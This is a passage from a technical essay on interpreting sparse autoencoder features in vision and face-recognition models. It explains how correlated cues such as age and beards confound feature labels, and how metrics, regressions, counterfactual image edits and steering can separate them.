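Units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four text collections. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for units and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. They also both saw one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, although there is little reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept.

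Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons: each collection occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, and nearby sentences in that space have similar meanings. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another. The same is probably true of face embeddings, since training pulls photographs of one person together. Researchers could check this by showing viewers the top images for random directions as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis on several datasets.

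Weaker activations can reveal a cue that isn't apparent in the top images. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a network to classify simple white shapes, using images in which squares were often on the left. The six images with the highest scores for "square" all showed large squares, and their positions didn't reveal the bias. But of six images with scores near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, because the network had learned to use position as evidence for a square.

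Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each unit of the image classifier ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how the network's predictions changed. On average, the 15 images that activated a unit most strongly accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%. One unit responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that about 85% of the units inspected responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study that considered only the highest activations had found 31%.

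*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method for naming units automatically, has a similar problem. Its descriptions fit the 0.1% of images that activated a unit most, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to them. This may be partly because the dataset contained too few images of each complex concept to fill these larger groups.

These results come from ordinary units, but the top images for an SAE latent can also hide a second condition, even though the latent is inactive on most images. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) named latents based on the 50 image patches that activated them most. One latent responded mainly to rear landing gear, but only on Boeing 737s. Two others responded to cabin windows, one on business jets and the other on airliners. A viewer who saw only the patches might call the first latent "landing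 gear" and miss the type of aircraft.

### Scoring a label against all the images

Suppose an SAE latent is active on the following shares of the 1,000 faces used in earlier examples:

| | Younger, no beard | Younger, beard | Older, no beard | Older, beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 640 | 80 | 160 | 120 |
| Share active | 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 40% |

The latent is active on about 52 faces, and 48 of them are older and bearded. We can score possible labels for it in several ways. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a label's recall as the share of images activating the latent that fit the label, and its precision as the share of images fitting the label that activate the latent. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both activate the latent and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

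| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Beard | 96% | 25% | 25% |
| Older | 96% | 18% | 18% |
| Older with a beard | 93% | 40% | 39% |

Asking people whether a label fits the top images measures only recall. By that measure, "older with a beard" is the worst of the four labels and "face" is perfect. IoU correctly ranks "older with a beard" first.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by randomly removing half of the correct labels and, separately, by adding extra labels. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Two popular metrics failed: the AUC (how well activations separate images with the concept from the rest) and the difference in average activation between those two groups. Evaluating a label on a mixture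 of top images and random ones also failed.

Some methods search for labels that combine several concepts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) joins concepts from a fixed list into logical formulas and keeps those with the highest IoU. It could find "older AND beard" for this latent if both concepts were on the list. However, the formula would describe only when the latent is active, so it could fit a weighted sum of the two concepts with a high threshold as well as it fits a true conjunction.

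*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature of a language model several descriptions. The method takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has another language model describe each cluster. If the descriptions differ a lot, the feature counts as polysemantic. This can separate unrelated concepts but is less suited to confounded ones. An image version would probably put older bearded men in all five clusters, and their similar descriptions would suggest a single concept. The evaluation of PRISM also relies on AUC and the difference in average activation, two metrics that failed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

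### Comparing the four cells

A better test compares images that differ in one cue and agree on the other. Researchers can first look at images from the whole activation range, including some just below the threshold, to decide which cues to test. They then need a new sample chosen without regard to activation, because picking strongly activating images would inflate the share that activate the feature for some combinations of cues. They should use one photograph per person where possible, and whoever labels the cues shouldn't know the activations.

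In the example, a beard raises the share of active images from 0.1% to 2% among younger faces, and from 1% to 40% among older ones. The difference between these two effects is called the interaction:

(40 − 1) − (2 − 0.1) = 37.1 percentage points.

If each cue added a fixed amount to the share of faces that activate the latent, only 2.9% of older bearded faces would activate it. If the labels are accurate, the latent also can't be a pure beard feature, because such a feature would respond equally often to beards at both ages. The result suggests that the latent responds to a conjunction of the cues or to a weighted sum of them with a high threshold.

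The uncertainty in the interaction depends on how many different people the photographs show. If all 1,000 faces belong to different people, the standard error is about 5 points. If there are instead 20 photographs of each person and the latent responds the same way to all 20, the 120 older bearded faces show only six men. The standard error is then about 21 points, and an interaction of 37 could be due to chance.

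We need the latent's values before the threshold is applied to distinguish a conjunction from a thresholded sum. The table gives two invented sets of average values, with standard deviations in brackets. Values are measured from the threshold, so an image activates the latent if its value is above zero.

| | Younger, no beard | Younger, beard | Older, no beard | Older, beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
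| Weighted sum | −3.00 (0.97) | −1.60 (0.78) | −1.65 (0.71) | −0.25 (1.00) |
| Sum plus a combination | −3.09 (1.00) | −2.05 (1.00) | −2.33 (1.00) | −0.25 (1.00) |

If the values in each cell follow a normal distribution, both rows produce the same four shares of active images. In the first row, the weighted sum, a beard adds 1.40 at either age. In the second row, it adds 1.04 to a younger face and 2.08 to an older one, so the latent also responds to the combination. If the latent were a pure conjunction, a beard would add nothing to a younger face. Anyone with the SAE's weights can calculate these values.

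### Regression with controls

Cells become very small when there are many cues to compare. Researchers can then use a regression, which estimates the effect of each cue while holding the others constant:

activation = a + b₁ × beard + b₂ × older + b₃ × (beard × older) + controls + error

Here "beard" and "older" are 1 or 0, and the controls are other cues, such as sex, hair colour and the angle of the head. If we code the latent as 1 when active and 0 when inactive, and leave out the controls, the regression reproduces the four cells, with a = 0.1, b₁ = 1.9, b₂ = 0.9 and b₃ = 37.1 percentage points. The coefficient on the product term, b₃, measures the interaction. A regression without that term could miss a conjunction.

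Controls matter because a cue can predict activation without affecting it. Suppose another latent is active on 30% of bearded faces, whatever their age, and on no faces without beards. In the 1,000 faces, it is active on 12.9% of the older ones and 3.3% of the younger ones because more of the older faces have beards. When the regression includes "beard", the estimated effect of age falls to zero.

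Oikarinen and Weng use a regression of this kind to describe units. Their method predicts a unit's activation over its whole range from a large set of concepts, keeps at most ten, and checks the prediction on new images. This can find several concepts in one unit, but the explanations are sums without product terms. Choosing a short list can also hide confounding. If beards predict most of what age predicts, the method may drop age even if age has its own effect.

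### Dividing the credit between correlated cues

Even a regression that includes every relevant cue leaves open how to divide the variation that two cues both predict. Take a feature whose value is 0.6 for a beard plus 0.4 for age, with no noise. Across the 1,000 faces, beards alone predict 77% of the variance in this feature and age alone predicts 58%. These add up to more than 100% because 35% of the variance is shared. There are several ways to allocate it:

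| Method | Beard | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Each cue on its own (marginal R²) | 77% | 58% |
| Only what each cue adds to the other (partial R²) | 42% | 23% |
| Shared part split equally (Shapley R²) | 59% | 41% |
| Shared part given to the stronger cue (ICON) | 77% | 23% |

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) present the last method, which they developed to find out whether a network relies on shortcuts, such as skin markings in photographs of suspected cancers. ICON takes the network's internal values and a list of labelled concepts, including the outcome the network predicts. It first finds the combination of concepts and the combination of internal values that vary together most strongly, removes what they explain, and repeats the search. For each pair of combinations, it then adds the concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the one with the largest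 weight. ICON credits each concept only with the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained. It also reports the share of variance that no listed concept explains.

Rane and colleagues tested this on simulated images with 100 concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the network. In the last hidden layer, ICON's error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative, partial R². When the irrelevant concepts were more strongly correlated with relevant ones, linear classifiers gave them 8 to 12 times as much importance, but ICON's scores hardly changed.

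They also trained skin-cancer classifiers on photographs, adding a microscope-lens artefact to some of the melanoma images. As the artefact became more common in training, ICON's estimate of its importance at the output rose from about zero to 43%. For a network trained without the artefact, the estimate stayed below 1% in the last two layers, even when nearly all the melanoma images in the test contained it. Estimates from linear classifiers were as high as 12%.

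In another test, a network predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex, while linear classifiers also linked it to several health-related concepts. Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, and accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. The drop supports ICON's result, because the retraining doesn't depend on how ICON allocates variance.

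ICON's rule suits a search for the main shortcut, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a feature is pure. In the example, it assigns all the shared variance to the beard, so the feature looks more like a beard feature than its weights of 0.6 and 0.4 suggest. The simulation did not test this problem because the concepts that influenced the images were independent of one another. Any concept that was merely correlated with them should have received no credit.

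A single latent also has only one value per image, which removes much of ICON's advantage. In the simulation, partial R² had a slightly lower error than ICON for the network's single output value (0.14 against 0.15). An ordinary regression with a product term is therefore a reasonable choice for one latent. Reporting both marginal and partial R² would show how much the result depends on the shared variance.

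### Scores based on how alike the images are

Instead of naming cues, Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure how similar the activating images are. Their MonoSemanticity score compares every pair of images using a separate image model, DINOv2, and averages the similarities. Pairs count for more if both images strongly activate the latent. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs, which would give any rarely active latent a score near zero. The reported scores make sense only as weighted averages.)

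The best of CLIP's own units scored 0.01, while the best SAE latents scored up to 1.00. In a study with 1,000 questions, people saw the images that most activated each of two units and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Their choices agreed with the score 79% of the time. The score can therefore identify units that respond to unrelated things.

The score can't identify a confounded feature whose images all show the same combination of cues, and it may even be higher for that feature than for one that responds to a single cue. Suppose DINOv2 gives two bearded faces a similarity of 0.8 if they are about the same age and 0.6 otherwise. A latent that responds equally to all 200 bearded faces scores 0.70, because about half of the pairs mix ages. A latent that responds only to the 120 older ones scores 0.80. One that responds to a single person would probably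 score even higher. The people in the study had no reason to correct for this, since images of older bearded men look similar and seem to focus on the same thing.

Pach and colleagues found that larger SAEs generally had higher top scores. Larger SAEs also have more room for latents that represent specific combinations of cues, so the higher scores may not mean that they separate cues better.

### Missing cues, unreliable labels and empty cells

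All the tests that use labels depend on which cues the researchers thought to include. A latent for white beards could produce the large interaction in the four-cell example without responding to age. This could happen if 40% of the older bearded men had white beards, compared with 2% of the younger ones, and there were a few labelling errors among the beardless faces. Researchers could not detect the mistake from the values before the threshold, because a beard would, on average, raise the latent's value more on an older face. They would have to label beard colour and compare white and dark beards within each age group, but the 80 younger bearded faces would include only one or two white beards, too few for a reliable comparison.

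Small labelling errors also matter when a latent is rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on 40% of older bearded faces and 0.1% of all others, as a latent for a true conjunction might be. If about 5% of the faces labelled "younger, beard" and 2% of those labelled "older, no beard" actually showed older bearded men, the latent would be active on about 2% and 1% of the faces in those groups. These results would match the example, and each cue would seem to have a small effect on its own.

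Automatic labels are riskier because their errors can follow the correlations that the test is meant to untangle. O'Mahony and colleagues trained a standard classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men make up only 1% of the training images. Its accuracy averaged 95.4% but fell to 47.8% in the worst of the four groups defined by hair colour and sex. If that group was blond men, as seems likely, the classifier would put about half of them in the wrong group. The researchers then retrained its last layer on images with scores near zero, which included many blond people with masculine features. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 85.5%, while the average fell to 90.9%.

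Labels from CLIP can have the same fault. Its gender classifications seem to depend partly on hair colour, since they improved when Joseph and colleagues suppressed the latents for blond hair. Oikarinen and Weng take many of their labels from SigLIP, a similar model. They recommend checking explanations with a different model, because a model can't be used to detect an error it also makes. But their own check uses another version of SigLIP, which may have learned many of the same correlations. Hand labels for the rarest cells would be a stronger check.

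Finally, some combinations of attributes appear in almost no images. If a dataset has hardly any photographs of bearded women, researchers can't tell whether a latent responds to beards in general or only to beards on men. They can still estimate separate effects for "beard" and "male" with a regression that has no product term, but only by assuming that a beard affects the latent equally on women's and men's faces.

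## Can changing one cue at a time settle the question?

Researchers can edit photographs to create combinations of traits that are missing from a dataset. For example, they can add a beard to a woman's face, or a white beard to a young man's, and measure how a feature's activation changes. If this counterfactual edit works as intended, the person, pose and lighting stay the same, so they cannot explain a change in activation.

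Removing a cue tests whether the feature can activate without it. Adding the cue to other images tests whether it is enough to activate the feature. The table shows both tests applied to the invented response patterns from the first section.

| Response pattern | Beard removed from an older face | Beard added to a younger face |
|---|---|---|
| Pure beard feature | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Weighted sum | 1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0.6 |
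| Conjunction | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Either-or feature | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Weighted sum, threshold 0.6 | 0.4 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Removing a beard can't distinguish a pure beard feature from a conjunction, which needs both a beard and an older face. This is why FaceMINT's beard edits didn't settle the role of age. Removal also makes beards look irrelevant to a feature that responds to either cue, because age keeps it active. Adding a beard to a younger face resolves both cases. To distinguish the conjunction from the weighted sum with a threshold, researchers also need the values before the threshold is applied.

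### Crossing age with beards

A full test of "Older men, beards" has to vary beard colour as well as age, since the latent might respond only to white beards. Each source face then needs six versions, and the possible explanations predict different results:

| Latent responds to | Younger, no beard | Younger, dark beard | Younger, white beard | Older, no beard | Older, dark beard | Older, white beard |
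|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any beard | off | on | on | off | on | on |
| White beards | off | off | on | off | off | on |
| Age with any beard | off | off | off | off | on | on |
| Age with a white beard | off | off | off | off | off | on |

The most useful versions are younger faces with white beards and older faces with dark ones. Adding the same beards to women's faces would test whether "men" belongs in the label. The source photographs should include bearded and clean-shaven people of both age groups. Otherwise, some combinations of age and beard would appear only in original photographs and others only in edited ones, and the latent might respond to traces of the editing.

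This design also needs fewer people, because everyone appears in every cell. Suppose a latent is active on 0.1%, 2%, 1% and 40% of images in the four basic combinations of age and beard, as in the previous section. If its responses to the four versions of a face are independent, 100 people are enough to estimate the interaction with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Unedited photographs needed 1,000 different people for the same precision.

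### Moving a bindi

To test the "Bindi" latent, researchers can remove the bindi from images of women who wear one. They can also add a bindi to images of women of similar age and appearance who don't wear one, and to images of people who look quite different. Putting a dot of the same size and colour on the cheek instead tests whether position matters.

| Latent responds to | Wearer, bindi removed | Similar woman, bindi added | Other face, bindi added | Other face, dot on cheek |
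|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bindi | off | on | on | off |
| Any coloured dot | off | on | on | on |
| A bindi together with the usual wearers' features | off | on | off | off |
| A weighted sum of the two | weaker | on | weaker | off |
| The usual wearers' features alone | on | on | off | off |

In the last row, the latent would be active on the similar women before anyone added a bindi, so the researchers must record activations before and after each edit. If the latent instead responds to a few specific individuals, it should stay active on them after the bindi is removed and be inactive on similar women.

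A researcher can make these edits without an image generator by pasting a coloured disc onto the forehead, or copying nearby skin over a real bindi, and leaving every other pixel unchanged. The pasted versions would also show how far a bindi alone moves the template. If a pasted bindi moves the template much less than FaceMINT's edits did, those edits probably changed more than the bindi.

### Covering a mouth

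"Mouth obstructed" could refer to a hidden mouth, to an object or to a particular kind of object. Comparing several objects in front of the same faces would help to separate these explanations:

| Latent responds to | Microphone at mouth | Hand over mouth | Cup at mouth | Face mask | Microphone beside cheek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden mouth | on | on | on | on | off |
| A microphone anywhere | on | off | off | off | on |
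| A microphone in front of the mouth | on | off | off | off | off |
| A solid object held to the mouth | on | off | on | off | off |

The microphone beside the cheek has to stay inside the cropped image, or it won't be part of the network's input. It should be on a stand, since holding it would add a hand to the image. The objects should hide about the same area of the mouth, although a mask covers more of the face. A mask pulled down under the chin would show whether the latent responds to the mask itself.

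Singers and speakers also open their mouths, so the set needs to include faces with an open mouth and no object. If those faces activate the latent, the respondent in the FaceMINT survey who wrote "Same expression" may have been right.

### Measuring the effect of a cue

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this kind of comparison into a single number. In their definition, f is a classifier's output, though it could equally be a latent's activation:

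CaCE = E[f(image) | do(cue = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(cue = 0)].

E means the average, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the cue instead of selecting images that already have it. The latent in the previous section seemed to respond to age only because more of the older faces had beards, so the causal effect of age on it is zero.

Goyal and colleagues tested the measure on images of a single red or green bar, either horizontal or vertical. They trained classifiers to recognise the bar's orientation and varied how closely colour was correlated with orientation. Since they had drawn the bars themselves, they could change the colour and calculate its true effect. They also estimated this effect with a variational autoencoder (VAE), an image generator trained on the same data, both by generating pairs of images that differed only in colour and by editing existing images.

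They repeated this with a gender classifier trained on CelebA, using blond hair as the cue. This case has no true value to compare against, so they used edits by StarGAN, another image generator, as the reference. The percentages in the table are the shares of horizontal and vertical bars that are red, and the shares of women and men who have blond hair.

| Data | Reference effect | Generated pairs | Edited images | Unedited images | TCAV score |
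|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blond hair, 60% and 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| Blond hair, 99% and 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 1.00 |

Comparing unedited images exaggerated the effect in every row, and TCAV gave colour a high score even when the classifier didn't use it. But editing existing bars captured only about half of the true effect in the second row. In another version, with 99% and 50% red bars, it gave an estimate of 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. A small effect from an edit is therefore weak evidence that a cue doesn't matter, unless the researcher has checked that the edit fully changed the cue.

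A single average can also hide that a latent responds only to a combination of cues. If a latent is active only on older bearded faces, and 28% of the faces in a dataset are older, the average causal effect of a beard is 0.28. In a dataset with equal numbers of older and younger faces, it is 0.5. Reporting the effect separately for each age group avoids this problem.

### Synthetic faces

Classifiers that predict gender made most of their errors on dark-skinned women in a set of photographs of parliamentarians. Almost none of the light-skinned women in those photographs had short hair, so skin tone and hair length were confounded. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) varied several cues at once on generated faces to find out what caused the errors.

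The researchers used StyleGAN2, a face generator trained on FFHQ. They asked people to rate 5,000 generated faces and used the ratings to fit a direction for each attribute. Shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, so they adjusted the directions to reduce such side effects. They then created 1,000 sets of eight faces, each covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

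Five people rated each attribute of each image, and the researchers used these ratings as labels instead of the attributes they had requested from the generator. Collecting the roughly 520,000 ratings online took about ten hours.

On these faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on the errors of two classifiers, while gender, hair length, age, makeup and facial hair all had significant effects. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that an effect of hair length had looked like an effect of skin tone in the photographs. The experiment suggests training on more short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone, rather than on more dark-skinned women, as the photographs suggested.

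*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended the approach to three public face-recognition models, using 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces and 555,000 human annotations. Both studies measured how well whole systems perform, but researchers could run similar faces through an SAE to test individual latents.

### What if the editor makes the same mistake?

The main objection to these experiments is that image generators learn from photographs in which the cues are already correlated. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening a man's hair often added a beard. They think the beards probably kept their classifiers from making more errors on long-haired men, by making those faces easier to recognise as male. Turning dark-skinned men into women tended to add earrings, which the raters had not been asked about. Goyal and colleagues warn of the same problem with their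 VAE.

An editor that adds a beard could also make the face look older. Suppose a latent responds only to age, and the editor makes one in five younger men look old enough to activate it. A researcher who sees the latent activate on a fifth of the edited faces might conclude that a beard is sometimes enough to activate it.

One safeguard is a neutral edit, which passes the same area through the editor without changing the cue. For example, the editor could replace a dark beard with another dark beard of the same length. If this lowers the latent's activation as much as removing the beard does, the drop after removal is weak evidence that the latent responds to beards.

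Researchers should also measure the other cues again after each edit. This is difficult for age because a beard can make someone look older, which can raise an age estimate from the whole face even if the edit changed nothing else. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that controlling for something the cue influences can hide part of the cue's effect. It would be better to cover the lower half of the face and ask people to judge age from the eyes, forehead and hair. If those estimates rise, the edit has changed more than the beard.

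Using several editors helps only if they make different errors, and two generators trained on similar photographs may both add wrinkles. Pasting avoids this problem for small or separate objects. In one test, Goyal and colleagues pasted the same object at the same place in pictures of bathrooms and showers, which gave them exact pairs with and without it. For beards, photographs of the same men before and after shaving would need no editor.

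People should check the edited images too. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed faces that looked fake or whose skin tone, hair length or gender was ambiguous, leaving 5,713 of their 8,000 images. But human checks can miss subtle artefacts that still affect a network.

Goyal and colleagues suggest two further checks on the generator, changing a cue that must have a large effect and changing one that should have none. On coloured digits, changing the digit had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and changing a random label unrelated to the digits had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check would be a clear warning, but passing both doesn't prove that the generator keeps age the same when it adds a beard.

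### Automating the experiments

Designing edits by hand is slow when an SAE has thousands of latents. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) automates the work with MAIA, a vision-language model that can find a unit's top-activating images, generate or edit pictures, and test how the unit responds. It uses each result to plan the next experiment. *AnyBottle* (2026) applies a version of MAIA to SAE latents. The agent must choose a label within 25 rounds, and its instructions recommend only one to three prompts or edits at a time, so a fully crossed design would take several rounds.

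In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) added a check on the conclusions of their agent, SAIA. SAIA first proposes what a model relies on. A separate language model then describes images that should score high or low if the proposal is correct, and an image generator creates them. If the scores don't separate the two groups well enough, SAIA starts another round of experiments. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

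The researchers built 130 object detectors with known dependencies, including one for glasses that responded more strongly when the wearer was older. SAIA's descriptions predicted the detectors' responses better than MAIA's did. SAIA did less well on unusual dependencies, such as glasses detectors that responded more strongly to younger wearers, probably because its language model is biased toward the usual associations. An agent like this might settle on "older men with beards" too early for the same reason.

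Ten more detectors each depended on two cues. Five required both, as in a wooden bench on a beach, and five responded to either one.

| Dependency | SAIA found both cues | MAIA found both cues |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues required | 80% | 0% |
| Either cue enough | 20% | 0% |

With five detectors of each kind, 80% is four detectors and 20% is one. Li and colleagues attribute SAIA's success on the first kind to low-scoring test images that included only one of the two cues. On the second kind, SAIA probably stopped once it had found one cue that worked. An agent could avoid this mistake by removing the first cue and looking for images that still activate the feature.

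SAIA's check also uses generated images, which can vary several cues at once. A prompt for "a teacher in a classroom" will probably produce children and desks as well, and all of them may affect the score. The agent can therefore predict a model's responses correctly without identifying which cue causes them.

### Blurring the image or switching off the latent

Recent work on vision SAEs has combined changes to the image with changes to the latents. Sharma tested eight latents from an aircraft classifier on the 50 image patches that activated each one most. He blurred either the patch and its surroundings or a random region of the same image. In separate tests, he set either the latent or a random one to zero across the whole image.

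| Change | Average fall in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur around the selected patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur around a random patch | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Selected latent set to zero | 0.098 | 0% |
| Random latent set to zero | 0.000 | 0% |

The random regions control for damage to the image. The selected regions clearly contain information the classifier uses, but most of that information doesn't depend on the one latent Sharma used to select them.

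Blurring part of an image shows where the important information is, but not which cue carries it. One latent responded to landing gear only on Boeing 737s. Blurring a single patch near the landing gear lowered its activation by 0.832, compared with 0.025 for a random patch, which confirms that the latent depends on something in that area. This test can't show whether the latent also depends on the rest of the 737, because the aircraft is still a 737 after the blur. Pasting the same landing gear onto another type of airliner would test that.

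Switching off a latent addresses a different question, which is how the rest of the model uses it. To do this carefully, Stevens and colleagues encode an activation vector with the SAE and save the reconstruction error. They then change one latent, rebuild the vector, add the saved error back and compare the model's outputs. Without the saved error, part of any difference could come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. They report that changing latents for bird markings changed the predicted species, and that suppressing "sand" or "grass" in a model that labels the regions of an image left other parts of the scene intact. The second result is more relevant to confounding because it includes what didn't change.

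### Steering a template and decoding the face

In face recognition, researchers can add a latent's output direction to a template and use a decoder to turn the result into a picture. If a direction named "beard" also makes the decoded face older, it may partly encode age. To check for this, researchers have to score every relevant attribute of the picture, not just the one the direction is named after.

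Todorov and colleagues built SCOUT to find and steer such latents from written descriptions. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on templates from four face-recognition networks. For each concept, CLIP compares photographs with three descriptions of the concept and three of its absence, and SCOUT selects the 1,024 highest-scoring and 1,024 lowest-scoring photographs. A latent's selectivity is

S = share of the first group that activates it − share of the second group that activates it.

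SCOUT keeps the ten latents with the highest selectivity, then checks their top 10,000 images. It accepts a latent if CLIP finds the concept in at least 80% of these images, a share the researchers call concept agreement.

| Concept | Network | Selectivity | Concept agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | AdaFace (vision transformer) | 0.794 | 100.0% |
| Singing | AdaFace (vision transformer) | 0.514 | 89.9% |
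| Forehead dot | AdaFace (convolutional) | 0.502 | 82.5% |
| Gray beard | ArcFace | 0.468 | 80.0% |
| Smiling | ArcFace | 0.249 | 83.9% |

Selectivity compares unedited photographs, so correlated cues can raise it. In the table of 1,000 faces, suppose a latent is active on half of the older faces and none of the younger ones, whether or not they have beards. It would be active on 30% of the bearded faces and 10% of the others, giving it a selectivity of 0.20 for "beard". Only 43% of the older faces have beards, so the agreement check would probably reject it. But that check can't reject a latent for a type of face in which the concept is nearly always present.

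The images that don't match a latent's label may be more useful than those that do. CLIP found no gray beard in about 2,000 of the top 10,000 images for "gray beard". If many of those images show clean-shaven older men, the latent probably responds to age. If they show white beards or beards that CLIP missed, the label is closer to correct. "Forehead dot" has about 1,750 such mismatches, which could show whether the latent responds to women who aren't wearing a bindi.

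To steer a template x, SCOUT adds the latent's output direction d, scaled to length 1, and rescales the result:

x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖.

Here α sets the strength. CLIP then scores the decoded face using a separate set of five positive and five negative descriptions, so success doesn't depend on the exact wording that selected the latent. The researchers repeat the scoring with all 100 ways of choosing three descriptions from each group. At α = 0.4, the average score for "bald" across 100 faces rose by 0.283 to 0.527, depending on the network.

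They also tried four other concepts with two decoders, the DeepFace Decoder and Arc2Face. The scores for all four, including "gray beard", rose with both decoders, although by different amounts. A fault in one decoder is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The changes also preserved identity. At α = 1, even the most disruptive latent added no more than 0.50 percentage points to the share of same-person pairs that a network wrongly rejected. The reported similarity between the original and steered templates is less informative, because if d is perpendicular to x, this similarity is 1/√(1 + α²) whatever d represents. At α = 0.4 the formula gives 0.93, and the reported values for "bald" are between 0.925 and 0.930.

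None of this shows that a latent changes only its named concept. SCOUT measures the gain in "gray beard" but not in age, hair colour or masculinity, so a face that gains a gray beard and 20 years could score as well as one that gains only the beard. CLIP also selects the latent and scores the result, so if it associates gray beards with old age, using separate descriptions can't correct that.

A fuller test would score the decoded faces for every cue on a list, have human raters check a sample, and compare the changes with those from random directions of the same length. The decoder could still make the faces look older on its own, because it learned what usually accompanies a gray beard. Researchers can bypass the decoder by measuring whether d moves templates along an age direction fitted to balanced photographs.

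Steering and editing can also disagree because they test different things. Editing a photograph tests what activates a latent, while steering tests the latent's output direction. Absorption can add age to the output direction but not to what activates the latent.

The same method works on CLIP because some diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can turn a CLIP embedding into an image. Researchers can increase one latent, decode the new embedding and see whether the expected object or style appears. However, a clear effect may require an activation far higher than any photograph produces, and the image is then weaker evidence of how the latent behaves on ordinary images. Researchers will also miss side effects if they check only for the expected change.

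### Images made to activate a latent

Unlike a top-activating photograph, an image optimised to activate a latent, as in the FaceMINT study, doesn't have to contain cues just because they usually appear together. If the image for a beard latent also shows wrinkles and white hair, these may well contribute to the activation. The network that keeps FaceMINT's images looking natural is untrained, so it can't have learned that beards go with age. But the recognition network was trained on faces, and its own mixture of cues can still appear in the image.

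The image shows one combination of cues that activates the latent strongly, but not which of those cues are necessary. Both a weighted sum and a conjunction of age and beards could produce an older bearded face. An either-or latent might produce only a beard, even though age would also activate it. If no recognisable image appears, the method may have failed to draw the concept.

Stevens and colleagues add that such images can be unrealistic or misleading and don't show whether the feature affects the model's behaviour. The images are more useful as a source of cues to test. If the image for "Older men, beards" contained white hair, a researcher could change the hair colour in ordinary photographs and see whether the latent's activation changed.

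## Can a mixed direction be separated into its parts?

When a test shows that a direction mixes two cues, the simplest fix is to subtract the unwanted part. Researchers who edit generated faces have done this since 2020, and their results show why it can work and where it fails.

### Subtracting one direction from another

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2020) introduced InterFaceGAN. They generated about 500,000 faces with a GAN and scored them for five attributes. For each attribute, they trained a linear SVM on the GAN's input vectors and used the SVM's weights, scaled to length 1, as the attribute's direction.

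The directions for age, gender and eyeglasses overlapped, and the attributes were also correlated in the generated faces:

| Attributes | Cosine similarity of directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age, gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age, eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile, age | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The GAN was trained on a high-resolution version of CelebA, in which older men wear glasses more often than other people. Moving a face along the age direction also tended to make it male, and adding glasses changed its age and gender. In a second generator, StyleGAN, making a face older could add glasses.

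To correct the age direction, Shen and colleagues subtract its projection on the eyeglasses direction:

corrected direction = n(age) − (n(age) · n(glasses)) × n(glasses).

With a cosine similarity of 0.38 between the age and eyeglasses directions, one step along the original age direction raises the age score by 1 and the eyeglasses score by 0.38. One step along the corrected direction, rescaled to length 1, raises the age score by 0.92 and leaves the eyeglasses score unchanged.

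To hold several attributes constant, we can subtract a direction's projection onto the plane that contains all of those attributes' directions. Subtracting the attributes one at a time can give a different result. If we remove age and then gender from the eyeglasses direction, the second subtraction reintroduces an age component, because the age and gender directions overlap. The result has a cosine similarity of −0.19 with the age direction, so adding glasses would make the face look slightly younger.

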